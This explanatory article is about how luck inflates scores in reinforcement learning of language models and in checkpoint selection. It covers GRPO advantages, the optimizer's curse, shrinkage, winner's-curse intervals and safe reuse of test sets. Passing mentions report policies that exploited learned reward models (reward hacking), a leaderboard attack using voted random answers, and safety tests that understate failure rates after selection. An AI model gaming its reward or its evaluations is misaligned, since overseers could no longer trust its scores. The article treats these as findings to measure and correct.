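# How outcome-based reinforcement and checkpoint selection can reward lucky policies

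## How luck enters training and checkpoint selection

In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempt, and training makes whatever scored well more likely. Developers of language models use it to teach mathematics, programming and other tasks in which a computer can check the answer. A training run produces a series of saved models, called checkpoints, and developers often test several and keep the one with the highest score.

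Training and checkpoint selection both rely on noisy scores. A model can reach a right answer by accident, and a saved model can score highest because the test questions happened to suit it. When a developer keeps the best-scoring model, its lead may shrink on a fresh test. The size of that drop affects which model a company ships and whether a new training method that scores two points above an old one is an improvement.

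### How a score changes the model

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) gives the standard definition of a policy as the rule by which an agent chooses actions as it interacts with an environment. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, meaning the average over everything that could have happened. Training has only a finite sample of attempts at a task, called rollouts, from which to estimate that average. In a language model, the policy is how the model chooses its next word, and training changes it by adjusting the model's internal numbers.

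Much recent work on reasoning uses an outcome reward, a score that depends only on how an attempt ends. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model only for giving correct final answers and using the required format. They placed no constraint on the reasoning before the answer because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would hold the model back.

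The verifier is the program or model that determines whether an outcome is rewarded. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model, describes several. For mathematics, a program cleans up the answer and compares it with a reference. For code, it runs a set of test cases. Open-ended chat has no reference answer, so another language model gives a score between 0 and 1. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) for training on checkable outcomes. Its verifier replaced the learned reward model of earlier methods and gave a fixed reward for a correct answer and nothing otherwise.

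A reward of 1 or 0 does not settle how strongly to reinforce a rollout. Many developers use GRPO (group relative policy optimization) for this, a method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question the policy produces a group of rollouts, the verifier scores them, and the training program computes an advantage for each:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

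Training raises the probability of rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. If one rollout in a group of eight is right, the group mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the right answer gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each wrong answer gets about −0.38. A careful derivation and a blind guess would both get +2.65, because the calculation depends only on whether the answers are right. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in the response gets the same advantage, including those in any faulty step.

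Accidental successes are not rare. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out that models with only general training on text can generate many wrong or incomplete chains of reasoning that happen to end in the right answer. If a policy has a one-in-twenty chance of guessing the answer on each rollout, at least one of eight rollouts will be correct about a third of the time. With sixteen rollouts, the number Guo and colleagues used, this happens more than half the time.

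Dividing by the standard deviation also makes rare successes count for more. In a group of eight answers, a lone right answer gets +2.65, while each right answer gets +1 if four are right. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias of the method, in which questions with nearly all right or nearly all wrong answers produce larger advantages. *Olmo 3* dropped the division for that reason. Without it, the lone success gets +0.875 and each success in the evenly split group gets +0.5, so a lucky success still gets extra weight, but 1.75 times as much instead of 2.65.

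Each such push is small. Guo and colleagues trained for 10,400 steps with 512 rollouts per step, over five million in all, and accuracy on AIME 2024, a 30-question mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Chance cannot produce a gain that large, but it can easily produce the gaps of a few points between neighbouring saved models, which checkpoint selection uses to choose among them.

### How a score picks the model

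A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training. Runs do not improve steadily, and some deteriorate towards the end, so developers have good reason to compare checkpoints instead of taking the last one. *Tulu 3*'s developers examined checkpoints every 40 to 100 steps and kept the one that scored best on a development set. For all three model sizes, that checkpoint came from before the end of the run. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) describes current practice as choosing by training or validation score, or searching every saved checkpoint by brute force.

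The selection set consists of the test items whose scores decide the choice of checkpoint. A held-out set contains items used in neither training nor selection, so only a held-out set can give the chosen checkpoint a fresh test. *AIPO* (2026) keeps the two separate. It sets aside part of the training corpus, scores every method on that part every 10 steps of a 200-step run, and keeps the checkpoint with the best score, never using the test sets to choose. *Credit Where It Matters* (2026), which studies agents that work in a computer terminal, also separates them and reserves the Terminal-Bench tasks for the final results.

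Other teams separate selection data from test data less strictly. *ReSI-Math* (2026) used 96 questions from each of two benchmarks for selection, and its main results cover the full benchmarks, including those questions. The researchers acknowledge that this may slightly inflate the scores, and they also report results without the overlap. The *Olmo 3* developers used their evaluation suite to choose candidates in the two fine-tuning stages before reinforcement learning, then asked each candidate informal questions before making a final choice.

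Selection sets can also be tiny. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes two checkpoints that teams at Microsoft shipped after reinforcement learning. Each had the top score in its run on a 19-item benchmark, and scores fluctuated between nearby checkpoints. The teams also ran controlled experiments on live users, so the small benchmark was not their only evidence.

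*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) reports that most RLVR papers don't specify how they select checkpoints. The paper recomputes its own results under several selection rules. The most generous rule picks the best checkpoint separately for each benchmark, so one run can supply a different model for every benchmark. Compared with using the checkpoint from a fixed point in training, that rule added an average of 1.98 points for the baseline methods and 1.71 for the new ones. Part of that gain may be real, since a run can peak and then decline, and part may be luck, but the comparison doesn't separate the two.

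A developer can also evaluate the final checkpoint of every run instead of selecting one by its validation score. *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation* (2026) did this with three training seeds per method. A training seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the order of the training data, so two seeds give two runs of the same recipe. Always using the final checkpoint prevents a lucky pick among checkpoints, but it also loses any real advantage that an earlier checkpoint had.

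The size of that loss depends on whether anyone could have found the better checkpoint in advance. In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) studied training on worked examples, which uses no rewards but also involves choosing a checkpoint. The median gap between the best and worst checkpoint of a run was 3.5 points. They warn that a limited selection set may not reliably reveal a gap that is visible after the fact, because the checkpoint that looks best may do so partly because of sampling variation.

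### Four sources of error in a score

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same model may answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed of the evaluation. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, with the most variation on tests of 30 and 40 questions. Independent answers to 30 questions cannot give a standard deviation much above 9 points, so the 15 is probably the gap between the best and worst runs. Averaging over repeated attempts shrinks this error quickly. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), fixed checkpoints made 32 attempts at each of 30 competition questions, and the average score varied by only about one point between repetitions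 of the test.

The choice of test questions introduces an error that rerunning the same questions cannot reduce. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of two models that score 50 and 52 on 100 true-or-false questions. Even if each model always gave the same answer to a given question, its score would typically change by about 5 on another equally good set of 100 questions. The two-point lead is therefore weak evidence that one model is better, and only testing on more questions would settle it.

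When a model answers each question once, one formula accounts for the randomness in both its sampled answers and the choice of questions. For a model that is right a fraction p of the time and is tested on n questions, the standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured score and the true one, is √(p(1 − p)/n). A model that is right 30% of the time, tested on 30 questions, has a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 30), or about 8 points, so any measured score from roughly 14% to 46% would be unremarkable. Reducing the standard error to one point would take 2,100 questions.

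Much of the item error, which comes from the choice of test questions, cancels when a tester compares two checkpoints question by question. Both checkpoints answer the same questions, and similar models tend to fail on the same ones. Wang found that in such paired comparisons, sampling the answers usually adds more noise than choosing the questions. For two training runs from the same starting checkpoint, tested on 500 programming tasks, the item error was about a sixth as large as the sampling error. Developers can therefore remove much of the noise between neighbouring checkpoints by testing each one several times or by averaging over consecutive checkpoints.

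Repeated tests of one model cannot reveal the effect of the training seed. *Credit Where It Matters* repeats its complete evaluation three times and states that the resulting spread applies to one trained checkpoint. Measuring variation between trained policies requires separate training runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between seeds was roughly twice the sampling error of a 1,000-question test. Training large models repeatedly is expensive, so *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes instead measuring how much the score moves over the last few checkpoints of a single run.

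Luck is the part of a policy's measured score that would not recur, on average, if someone tested the same policy again. It can come from the answers the policy happens to sample and the test items that happen to be drawn. These inflate the selected checkpoint's score, and the inflation is measured as its score on the selection set minus its score on a held-out set. The training seed is luck in a slightly different sense. A fortunate seed can produce a policy that really is better and stays better on new questions, but the training recipe would not, on average, achieve the same score if someone ran it again. A company that ships one checkpoint can therefore be content with a lucky seed, though a researcher would be wrong to credit the method for it.

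If a verifier accepts a certain kind of wrong answer every time, a policy that produces such answers will score well because of a systematic mistake, not luck. It will also score well on held-out questions marked by the same verifier, so they will not expose the problem. Guo and colleagues avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen policies exploit the weaknesses of such models in large-scale training, a problem called reward hacking. Verifiers can also make random mistakes, and *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the research on verifier noise in RLVR.

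### Where researchers disagree

Three lines of research differ on how serious these effects are. Decision analysts expect the option with the highest estimated value to disappoint on average, an effect they call the optimizer's curse. Work on test-set reuse suggests that developers can return to the same items many times without much harm. Research on noisy rewards suggests that random reward errors mostly slow learning and seldom misdirect it. The disagreement is about whether the effects of lucky outcomes persist or average out over a training run, and whether training reinforces lucky right answers over sound reasoning. It is also about how large the noise between runs is compared with the real differences between methods, and how much of a selected winner's lead remains on fresh data.

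## The view that a winner's score is partly luck

Decision analysts help organisations choose between options of uncertain value, such as investments or research projects. They estimate each option's value and usually recommend the one with the highest estimate. A developer who tests twenty checkpoints and keeps the top scorer does the same, so the analysts' reasons for expecting disappointment also apply to checkpoints.

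### From oil leases to the optimizer's curse

The oil industry ran into this problem first. Companies bid for the right to drill on a tract without knowing how much oil lies under it. The oil is worth roughly the same to all of them, so the highest bid tends to come from a company that has overestimated the amount. Three employees of the oil company Arco, Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell, described this in 1971 and called it the winner's curse. According to AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, Arco had once won everything it bid for in a sale, was short of money for a couple of years afterward, and wanted the three to prevent a repeat. Thaler (1988) quotes them as saying that a winner might feel fine after beating two or three rivals but should feel "ill" after beating fifty. *On Competitive Bidding* formalized their claim and found that it applies to much more than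 oil leases.

The effect doesn't require rival bidders. Brown (1974) wrote about the apparent bias in companies' revenue estimates for their own investment projects. Harrison and March (1984) called the difference between the expected and actual results of a chosen option "postdecision surprise". Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named the general effect and argued that their own profession had not appreciated it. In an auction, many companies estimate the value of one tract, while in Smith and Winkler's problem, one decision maker estimates the value of many options. In both cases, the highest estimate wins, and it is more likely than the others to contain a large error in its favour.

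### Why the highest estimate is too high

Smith and Winkler assume only that each estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would equal the true value on average if someone repeated the measurement many times. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof of what follows. Write V for an option's estimate and v for its true value. Let "top" be the option with the highest estimate and "best" the option with the highest true value, which may or may not be the same one. Then

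V(top) − v(top) ≥ V(top) − v(best) ≥ V(best) − v(best)

The first inequality holds because no option has a higher true value than "best", and the second because no option has a higher estimate than "top". The test doesn't affect which option is truly best, so that option's estimate is right on average and the last difference averages zero. The first difference, the disappointment, must therefore average zero or more. It averages zero only if no other option ever outscores the best one.

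The proof gives the direction of the error but not its size. Smith and Winkler's simplest example has three options, each worth exactly zero, whose estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the decision maker's expected disappointment is 0.85. With two options it is 0.56 standard deviations, with five it is 1.16 and with ten it is 1.54. It then grows slowly, to 1.87 with 20 options and 2.5 with 100. If ten checkpoints were equally good and their scores had the same kind of error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the winner's score would be about 3 points too high on average.

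Equal options are the worst case, because there is no better option for the test to find. Smith and Winkler also simulated three options with evenly spaced true values, widening the gap step by step. A simulation error made their original figures for this case too small, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected. The gaps and disappointments below are in standard deviations of the estimation error.

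| Gap between neighbouring options | Expected disappointment, 2006 figure | Expected disappointment, corrected figure | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

The 2006 figures seem to compare the winner's estimate with the best option's value instead of the chosen option's value. At a gap of 2, the chosen option is worth about 1.84 on average, since the decision maker picks the best one (worth 2) 92% of the time and nearly always picks the middle one (worth 0) otherwise. Adding the corrected disappointment of 0.21 gives an average winning estimate of 2.05, which is 0.05 above the best option's value. The correction matters for checkpoints because neighbouring ones rarely differ by much more than the noise. When the gap equals the noise, the winner's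 score is too high by about half a standard deviation, more than twice what the original paper implied.

The bias also remains after averaging over many selections. In the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), Andrew Gelman considers someone who picks the better-looking of two options in each of many situations and then averages the winning estimates. Averaging usually cancels errors because some are high and some low, but here each winning estimate is too high on average. The same problem arises when picking a separate checkpoint for each benchmark, the most generous of the selection rules compared in *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind*. Suppose ten equally good checkpoints are scored on six benchmarks, with an independent error of 2 points on each score. Picking the best checkpoint for each benchmark inflates the six-benchmark average by about 3.1 points, while picking the single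 checkpoint with the highest average inflates it by about 1.3.

Gelman stresses that the winner's curse makes the estimate too optimistic but doesn't make the choice a bad one. The top scorer may well be the best option available. A developer has to work out how much of its lead is real to know how good it is.

### How much of a lead is real

The answer depends on how much the candidates truly differ. Suppose the true values of N checkpoints follow a normal distribution with standard deviation τ, and the errors in their scores are independent and normal with standard deviation σ. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, adds up across independent sources, so the measured scores have a total spread of √(τ² + σ²). The winner's expected lead over the average checkpoint is

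expected lead = e × √(τ² + σ²)

where e is the expected maximum of N draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. These are the numbers from the worthless options: 0.85 for three candidates, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty.

A high score reflects both quality and good fortune. With normal distributions, quality accounts on average for a fixed fraction of a score's distance from the mean, equal to the true variance divided by the total variance. The fraction is the same at every score, including the highest, so

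real part of the lead = expected lead × τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²)

and the rest is luck.

A developer might choose among 20 checkpoints whose true scores have a standard deviation of 1 point. If each checkpoint answers about half the questions correctly, testing it once on 280 questions adds noise with a standard deviation of about 3 points. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of 3.16 points, and the winner's expected lead over the average checkpoint is 5.9 points. Only a tenth of the variance comes from real differences, so 0.6 points of the lead are real and 5.3 are luck. With about 10,000 questions, the noise falls to half a point and the expected lead to 2.1 points, of which 1.7 are real. A developer who compared the two leads would prefer the first winner, although the second is better by about a point on average.

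The formula also helps a developer decide whether to test more checkpoints or use more questions. With 3 points of noise, saving and testing 100 checkpoints instead of 20 raises the real gain from 0.59 to 0.79 points, while the apparent lead grows from 5.9 to 7.9. Testing the original 20 on four times as many questions halves the noise and raises the real gain to 1.04 points, with a fifth less testing than the 100 checkpoints would need. Adding checkpoints helps in this model because even a noisy comparison is better than a random pick, but most of the extra apparent lead is luck. How well the formula predicts the drop for actual language models has to be measured.

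Safety tests have the same weakness, and the error can hide dangerous behavior. Suppose 20 checkpoints all misbehave on 2% of prompts, and a developer gives each one its own 200 tests. Each checkpoint should fail about four tests, but has about a 9% chance of failing at most one. The chance that at least one of the 20 does this well is 1 − 0.91²⁰, or about 85%. The developer would then see a failure rate of 0.5% or less for a model that fails 2% of the time.

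There is even a 30% chance that some checkpoint passes all 200 tests. The usual statistical calculation puts the failure rate of a model with no failures in 200 tests below 1.5%, with 95% confidence. That estimate would be wrong here, because the calculation assumes that the developer chose the model before seeing its results. Another 200 tests on the chosen checkpoint would probably reveal the error, since it has a 91% chance of failing at least two of them.

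### Shrinking the scores

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which states how likely the various true values are before anyone sees the test results. They call it "disciplined skepticism". In the normal case the combined estimate is

adjusted score = prior mean + [τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²)] × (measured score − prior mean)

This adjustment, called shrinkage, pulls each score towards the average of comparable candidates, more strongly when the score is noisier. The fraction in brackets is the real share of a lead, so the adjustment removes the part that is, on average, due to luck.

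The remedy works because the adjusted score is accurate in a different sense from the test score. A test score is right on average across repeated tests of one model. A developer has only one set of results, and needs an estimate that is right on average across all the models that could have produced them. If the prior is correct, the adjusted score is right in this sense for every candidate, and it remains so for the candidate that wins. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023) explain why in *Inference on Winners*: the scores already determine who wins, so learning the winner's identity adds no information.

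If every candidate has the same noise and the same prior, shrinkage leaves their order unchanged, so the developer keeps the same checkpoint but expects a lower score from it. With unequal noise, the choice can change. Suppose checkpoint A scores 62% on 30 questions and checkpoint B scores 60% on 1,000, and earlier experience suggests that such checkpoints average 55% with a standard deviation of 2 points. A's score has a standard error of 8.9 points, so shrinkage keeps only about 5% of its 7-point lead over the prior mean, giving an adjusted score of 55.3%. B's standard error is 1.5 points, so shrinkage keeps 62.5% of its 5-point lead, giving an adjusted score of 58.1%. The developer should keep B. A would need to score 62% on about 475 questions to match B's adjusted score.

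A commenter under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a similar puzzle about ten boxes of gold coins. One box is accurately labeled as holding 50 coins. The other nine have unreliable labels ranging from 36 to 60. The commenter advises against choosing the box labeled 60, because noise has probably inflated the highest of the nine labels a lot, and then reveals that each of those nine boxes holds 45 coins.

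### Where the prior comes from

The remedy depends on a good prior, and Ben-Haim asks where a decision maker would get one, an objection that commenters under the LessWrong post also raised. In the example of the two checkpoints, the choice depends little on the prior's spread, because B stays ahead until the spread exceeds about 14 points, far more than checkpoints of one run usually differ. The adjusted scores are much more sensitive to the spread. If it were 10 points instead of 2, A's adjusted score would be 58.9% and B's 59.9%. A developer can therefore be fairly sure which checkpoint to keep without knowing what accuracy to promise.

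One solution is to estimate the prior from the candidates. Their measured scores should have a variance of about τ² + σ², so the developer can calculate σ² from the number of questions and subtract it to estimate τ². Statisticians call this empirical Bayes. It is least precise when noise dominates. With a true spread of τ = 1 and noise of σ = 3, the total variance is 10, but an estimate of it from 20 checkpoints has a standard error of about 3.2. The subtraction could easily give 4, or an impossible −2, when the right answer is 1. Data from earlier training runs would make the estimate steadier if those runs resembled the new one.

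How well shrinkage works also depends on the shape of the prior. Andrews and colleagues examined estimates of how much children's prospects improve when they grow up in particular American neighbourhoods. Researchers commonly apply shrinkage with a normal prior to such data. In simulations based on these estimates, the method's 95% intervals contained the truth between 1% and a little over 80% of the time, depending on the region. They did worse on average where the normal distribution fitted badly. Shrinkage reduced the bias in the winners' estimates but didn't remove it.

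Ben-Haim describes an alternative that needs no prior. The decision maker sets the lowest acceptable result and asks how large an error, relative to each estimate's uncertainty, would bring an option below it. If the minimum is 57%, checkpoint A has a margin of 5 points, or 0.6 standard errors, and B has a margin of 3 points, or 1.9 standard errors, so B is the more robust choice. If the minimum rises above about 59.6%, the order reverses, because B then has almost no margin, while A's uncertainty leaves some room for success. The decision maker has to decide what is good enough instead of guessing about the candidates, which a company with a fixed release requirement may find easier.

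### Related candidates and shared errors

The calculations so far assume that the errors in different scores are independent, but the errors for checkpoints of one run are not. Smith and Winkler show why this matters with an example of two equally good options. Each option's estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the winner's estimate is too high on average. If the errors are always the same, both estimates are too high half the time and too low the other half, so the winner's estimate is right on average.

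Checkpoints that answer the same questions fall between these extremes, and only the error specific to each checkpoint can make one win by luck. If the errors have a standard deviation of 3 points and all 20 checkpoints share three-quarters of the variance, the specific part has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. For equally good checkpoints, the expected inflation falls from 5.6 points to 2.8. Applying the independent-error formula with each score's full standard error therefore overstates the inflation. But neighbouring checkpoints also tend to be similar in true quality, which makes τ smaller, so a lead between them can still be mostly luck.

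Shrinking the winner's score towards the group's average cannot remove errors common to all candidates. Suppose a faulty verifier accepts enough wrong answers to add 5 points to every checkpoint's score. The winner's score and the average are then both 5 points too high, so the adjusted score is also 5 points too high.

### When a higher score is worse news

In the normal model, a higher score always indicates a better candidate, though the difference in merit is smaller than the difference in score. Denrell and Liu (2012) showed that this relation can reverse at the top. *A normative theory of luck* explains that exceptional success tends to occur where success reinforces itself, and that early luck can overwhelm merit in such settings. The most successful can then have less merit, on average, than the moderately successful. In a 1977 model by March, expected merit only levels off at the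 top, because competition has already removed the weak and those who remain are all highly skilled. Late checkpoints from a successful run may likewise have little real difference between them for a test to detect.

Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection is Worse*, show that whether selection backfires can depend on how luck is distributed. They simulated 50 firms, on average half of them skilled (worth 1) and half unskilled (worth 0). A firm's performance was its skill plus a luck term that it received on entry and kept for life. In each round, new firms replaced the worst-performing tenth. When luck followed a normal distribution, the proportion of skilled firms rose over time. When luck followed a long-tailed distribution, in which extreme values are far more common, the proportion rose at first and then fell back to about half, and firms that had survived 100 rounds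 were less likely to be skilled than firms that had survived 20.

A calculation with their two distributions shows why. If luck is normally distributed, a firm with a performance of 3 has a 92% chance of being skilled, and the chance keeps rising with performance. If luck is long-tailed, the chance peaks at 72% for a performance of about 1.6 and falls to 55% at 10, because a result that high requires extraordinary luck and one point of skill makes little difference to it.

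The decline disappeared when the researchers redrew every firm's luck in each round. Survivors then had to pass many separate tests, which firms rarely do by luck alone, and the proportion of skilled firms rose under both distributions. This is a reason for developers to score finalists on new questions instead of the ones used to select them.

An average over hundreds of questions has no long tail, so ordinary test noise is unlikely to reverse the ranking of checkpoints. A reversal is more likely when a leaderboard mixes scores of very different reliability. If some candidates answered 30 questions and others 1,000, the highest scores will come mostly from the shorter test, so a very high score is partly a sign of poor measurement.

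### Confidence intervals for a winner

Andrews and colleagues don't use a prior. They take the winner as given and estimate the range of true values consistent with its score. Their main example is JOBSTART, a trial of job training for American high-school dropouts at 13 sites in the 1980s. The programme had little effect at 12 of them, but in San Jose it raised earnings over the third and fourth years by more than $6,500 per person. The US Department of Labor then tried the San Jose model at 12 new sites, where the estimated effect was a loss of $1,135.

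San Jose was so far ahead of the other sites in the trial that noise was unlikely to have decided the winner, and correcting its estimate for the winner's curse changed it by no more than $3. The bias could have been much larger. In simulations based on the trial, with realistic differences between sites, the estimate for the top site was too high nearly 90% of the time, typically by almost $2,000, and the usual 95% confidence interval contained the true effect less than 82% of the time. Even after the correction, the data strongly suggested that the programme's effect differed between San Jose and the new sites, possibly because San Jose had close ties with local employers that the others couldn't reproduce.

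The correction depends on how close the runner-up is. Suppose the winning checkpoint scores 62%, the runner-up scores 61% and the standard error is 3 points. The winner would not have won with a score below 61%, so its score comes from a distribution cut off at that point. The corrected score is about 56.5%, the true score at which 62% would be the median of the cut-off distribution. If the runner-up had scored 52%, the cut-off would hardly matter and the corrected score would still be 62%.

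The correction may seem excessive, since the corrected score of 56.5% is well below the runner-up's raw score. The corrected score is also very uncertain, because a score just above the cut-off is compatible with a wide range of lower true values. The researchers therefore recommend a hybrid as the default. It first calculates a wide interval that allows for the number of candidates, then applies the cut-off correction within it. In the neighbourhood data, the uncorrected estimates put the average benefit of the selected areas at 12.25 percentile points of adult income. Most of this apparent benefit remained after correction, with the hybrid estimating 10.27 points and the pure cut-off method 8.19. The hybrid's intervals were also much narrower, with an average width of 3.58 points compared with 21.46.

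More data does not always remove the problem. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) describes selection bias as mainly a small-sample effect, which builds up while models are close together and hardly grows once a leader has emerged. Andrews and colleagues call this kind of reasoning incomplete, because for any sample size some differences are too small for the test to resolve. The bias depends on how far apart the best candidates are compared with the uncertainty in their scores. A test of 10,000 questions is large enough to distinguish checkpoints that differ by 3 points, but too small if they differ by 0.3.

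Statisticians are still refining the intervals. *Valuing Winners* (2026) found the hybrid intervals wider than necessary in its own simulations. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) criticises several earlier methods whose intervals stay equally wide no matter how obvious the winner is. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) adds a controlled amount of randomness to the selection, which shortens the intervals while choosing almost as well. It lists top-ranked models on leaderboards among the uses. Selection also biases estimates for losers. *Inference for Losers* (Andrews, Bowen and colleagues, 2022) shows that estimates near the bottom of a ranked table are too low, so a developer who discards the worst checkpoint of a run probably underestimates it.

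A held-out set is simpler than any of these corrections. If a developer selects on one half of the questions and reports the score on the other half, the reported score has no selection bias. However, the choice is worse because the selection uses less data. In the JOBSTART simulations, splitting the data in half reduced the true effect of the chosen site by $514 on average, or about 26%. The luck formula gives a similar loss for the 20 checkpoints with 3 points of noise, where halving the selection set reduces the real gain from 0.59 points to 0.43. A developer who can write new questions after making the choice avoids this loss.

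Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, propose calculating the expected optimism and subtracting it, so that all the data can be used to make the decision. They tested this on a portfolio of 40 assets with 100 observations. The raw data made the portfolios look better than they were, while repeatedly splitting the data into five parts made them look worse than they were. The corrected estimates were accurate enough to identify the best setting. The method requires a mathematical description of how the data determine the decision.

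The decision analysts' problem grows when a computer searches a huge space of policies instead of comparing a short list. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, study rules for deciding which person should receive which treatment. An optimizer that relies on a model's predictions can find rules that look good only because the predictions are wrong, and more complex rules give it more errors to exploit. Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method that repeatedly takes the maximum of noisy value estimates, develops a related bias during training. Bastani and colleagues note that corrections for the winner's curse fix the estimate of a policy's value but don't find a better policy. Their method accounts for how the policy will later be evaluated while it searches. The policy most likely to pass stays close to existing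 practice and makes a small improvement with high confidence. Beyond that point, larger expected gains are harder to confirm.

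## The view that a test set can be reused safely

Researchers scored new image-recognition models on the same two test sets for almost ten years, often designing each model after seeing how earlier ones had done. By the decision analysts' reasoning, the best scores on those tests should have become badly inflated. Two lines of work suggest that this need not happen. In 2015, theorists designed ways of releasing test scores that provably keep the scores accurate over many uses. In 2019, two empirical studies compared old scores with scores on fresh data and found that reuse without such protection had done little harm.

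### One choice among fixed candidates

In the simplest case, a developer tests k finished models on the same n items, having settled on all of them before seeing any result. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from a standard bound for this case. The probability that at least one score differs from its true value by more than ε is at most 2k × exp(−2ε²n). Setting that probability to 5% and solving for ε gives

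ε = √(ln(2k/0.05) ÷ (2n))

With 20 candidates, the bound is 33 points on a 30-item test and 6 points on a 1,000-item test. This is a worst-case limit, so the usual error is smaller. If the 20 candidates were equally good, answered about half the items correctly and had independent errors, the highest score would on average be about 17 points too high on 30 items and 3 points too high on 1,000.

The number of candidates matters much less than the number of items, because it enters the bound through a logarithm. With 1,000 items, going from 20 candidates to 2,000 raises the bound only from 5.8 to 7.5 points. The number of candidates a developer can safely test therefore grows exponentially with the number of items. A developer who wants every score to be within 5 points of the truth can test three candidates with 1,000 items, about 550 with 2,000, and about 12 million with 4,000.

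### Why adapting to earlier scores is worse

The bound assumes that no score influences which models are tested later. In practice, developers use one result to decide what to try next and then test the new model on the same items. This adaptive reuse can make the test scores far less reliable than a single choice would.

Blum and Hardt illustrate the danger of reusing a test set with a leaderboard attack that requires no knowledge of the subject. Suppose a test has 4,000 yes-or-no questions. The attacker submits many sheets of random answers, keeps those that score at least 50%, and answers each question by a majority vote among the kept sheets. A kept sheet gets only about 50.6% right on average, but voting combines these small advantages. With 400 random sheets, the combined sheet should score about 57%, and with 1,600 about 64%, although it would get 50% on new questions. Picking the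 best single sheet would yield only 52.3% and 52.7%. With k random sheets and n questions, the false gain grows in proportion to √(k/n) for voting and √(ln k/n) for picking one winner.

A developer can accidentally do something similar by trying fifty small changes to a training recipe and keeping every one that raises the score. This also combines many choices that each fit the test items slightly too well.

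Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, in *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, explain the problem by counting the analyses that someone would have run if the data had been different. A different first score would have led to a different second model, and so on, so the number of possible models grows exponentially with the number of rounds. The one-round bound still holds if k counts all these possible models. For 20 models tested in turn on 1,000 items, k is about 1,001¹⁹ if the developer sees each exact score, and the bound rises from 6 points to 26. If the developer learns only whether each model beat the previous best, k is much smaller and the bound is about 9 points.

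Restricting what the developer learns can therefore protect a test set. The table shows how the number of safe queries (requests for a score) grows with the number of test items.

| How the developer uses the test set | Growth in safe queries |
|---|---|
| All models fixed in advance | Exponential |
| Adaptive, with exact scores | Linear |
| Adaptive, with noise added to every score | Roughly quadratic |
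| Adaptive, through Thresholdout | Exponential, if the number of overfitted models grows less than quadratically |
| Adaptive, with only "pass" or "fail" | Exponential, until a few models have passed |

Doubling the test set doubles the number of safe queries if scores are exact, and roughly quadruples it if noise is added to them. Theorists have shown, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient method can accurately answer many more than n² arbitrary adaptive queries on a test set of n examples. Thresholdout can exceed that limit because it solves an easier problem.

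### How Thresholdout works

Thresholdout gives the developer a training set to use freely and a holdout set that only a program can read. For each model, the developer asks the program how accurate it is. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, specify these steps:

1. The program calculates the model's average score on the training set and on the holdout set.
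2. It compares the gap between the two scores with a threshold, such as 1 point, plus some random noise.
3. If the gap is below the noisy threshold, the program returns the training score. The developer learns only that the two scores roughly agree.
4. If the gap is above it, the model has overfitted the training set. The program returns the holdout score with noise added, draws new noise for the threshold, and subtracts one from a budget.
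5. When the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about people without exposing anyone's data. With the noise added, replacing one item in the holdout set barely changes the probability of any answer, so the answers can't depend much on the quirks of particular items. The researchers proved that conclusions drawn from such answers also hold, with high probability, for new data from the same source.

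Apart from constants and a slowly growing factor, this protection requires a holdout set √B times as large as the same number of models fixed in advance would need, where B is the budget. A budget of 100 overfitted models therefore requires roughly ten times as many items.

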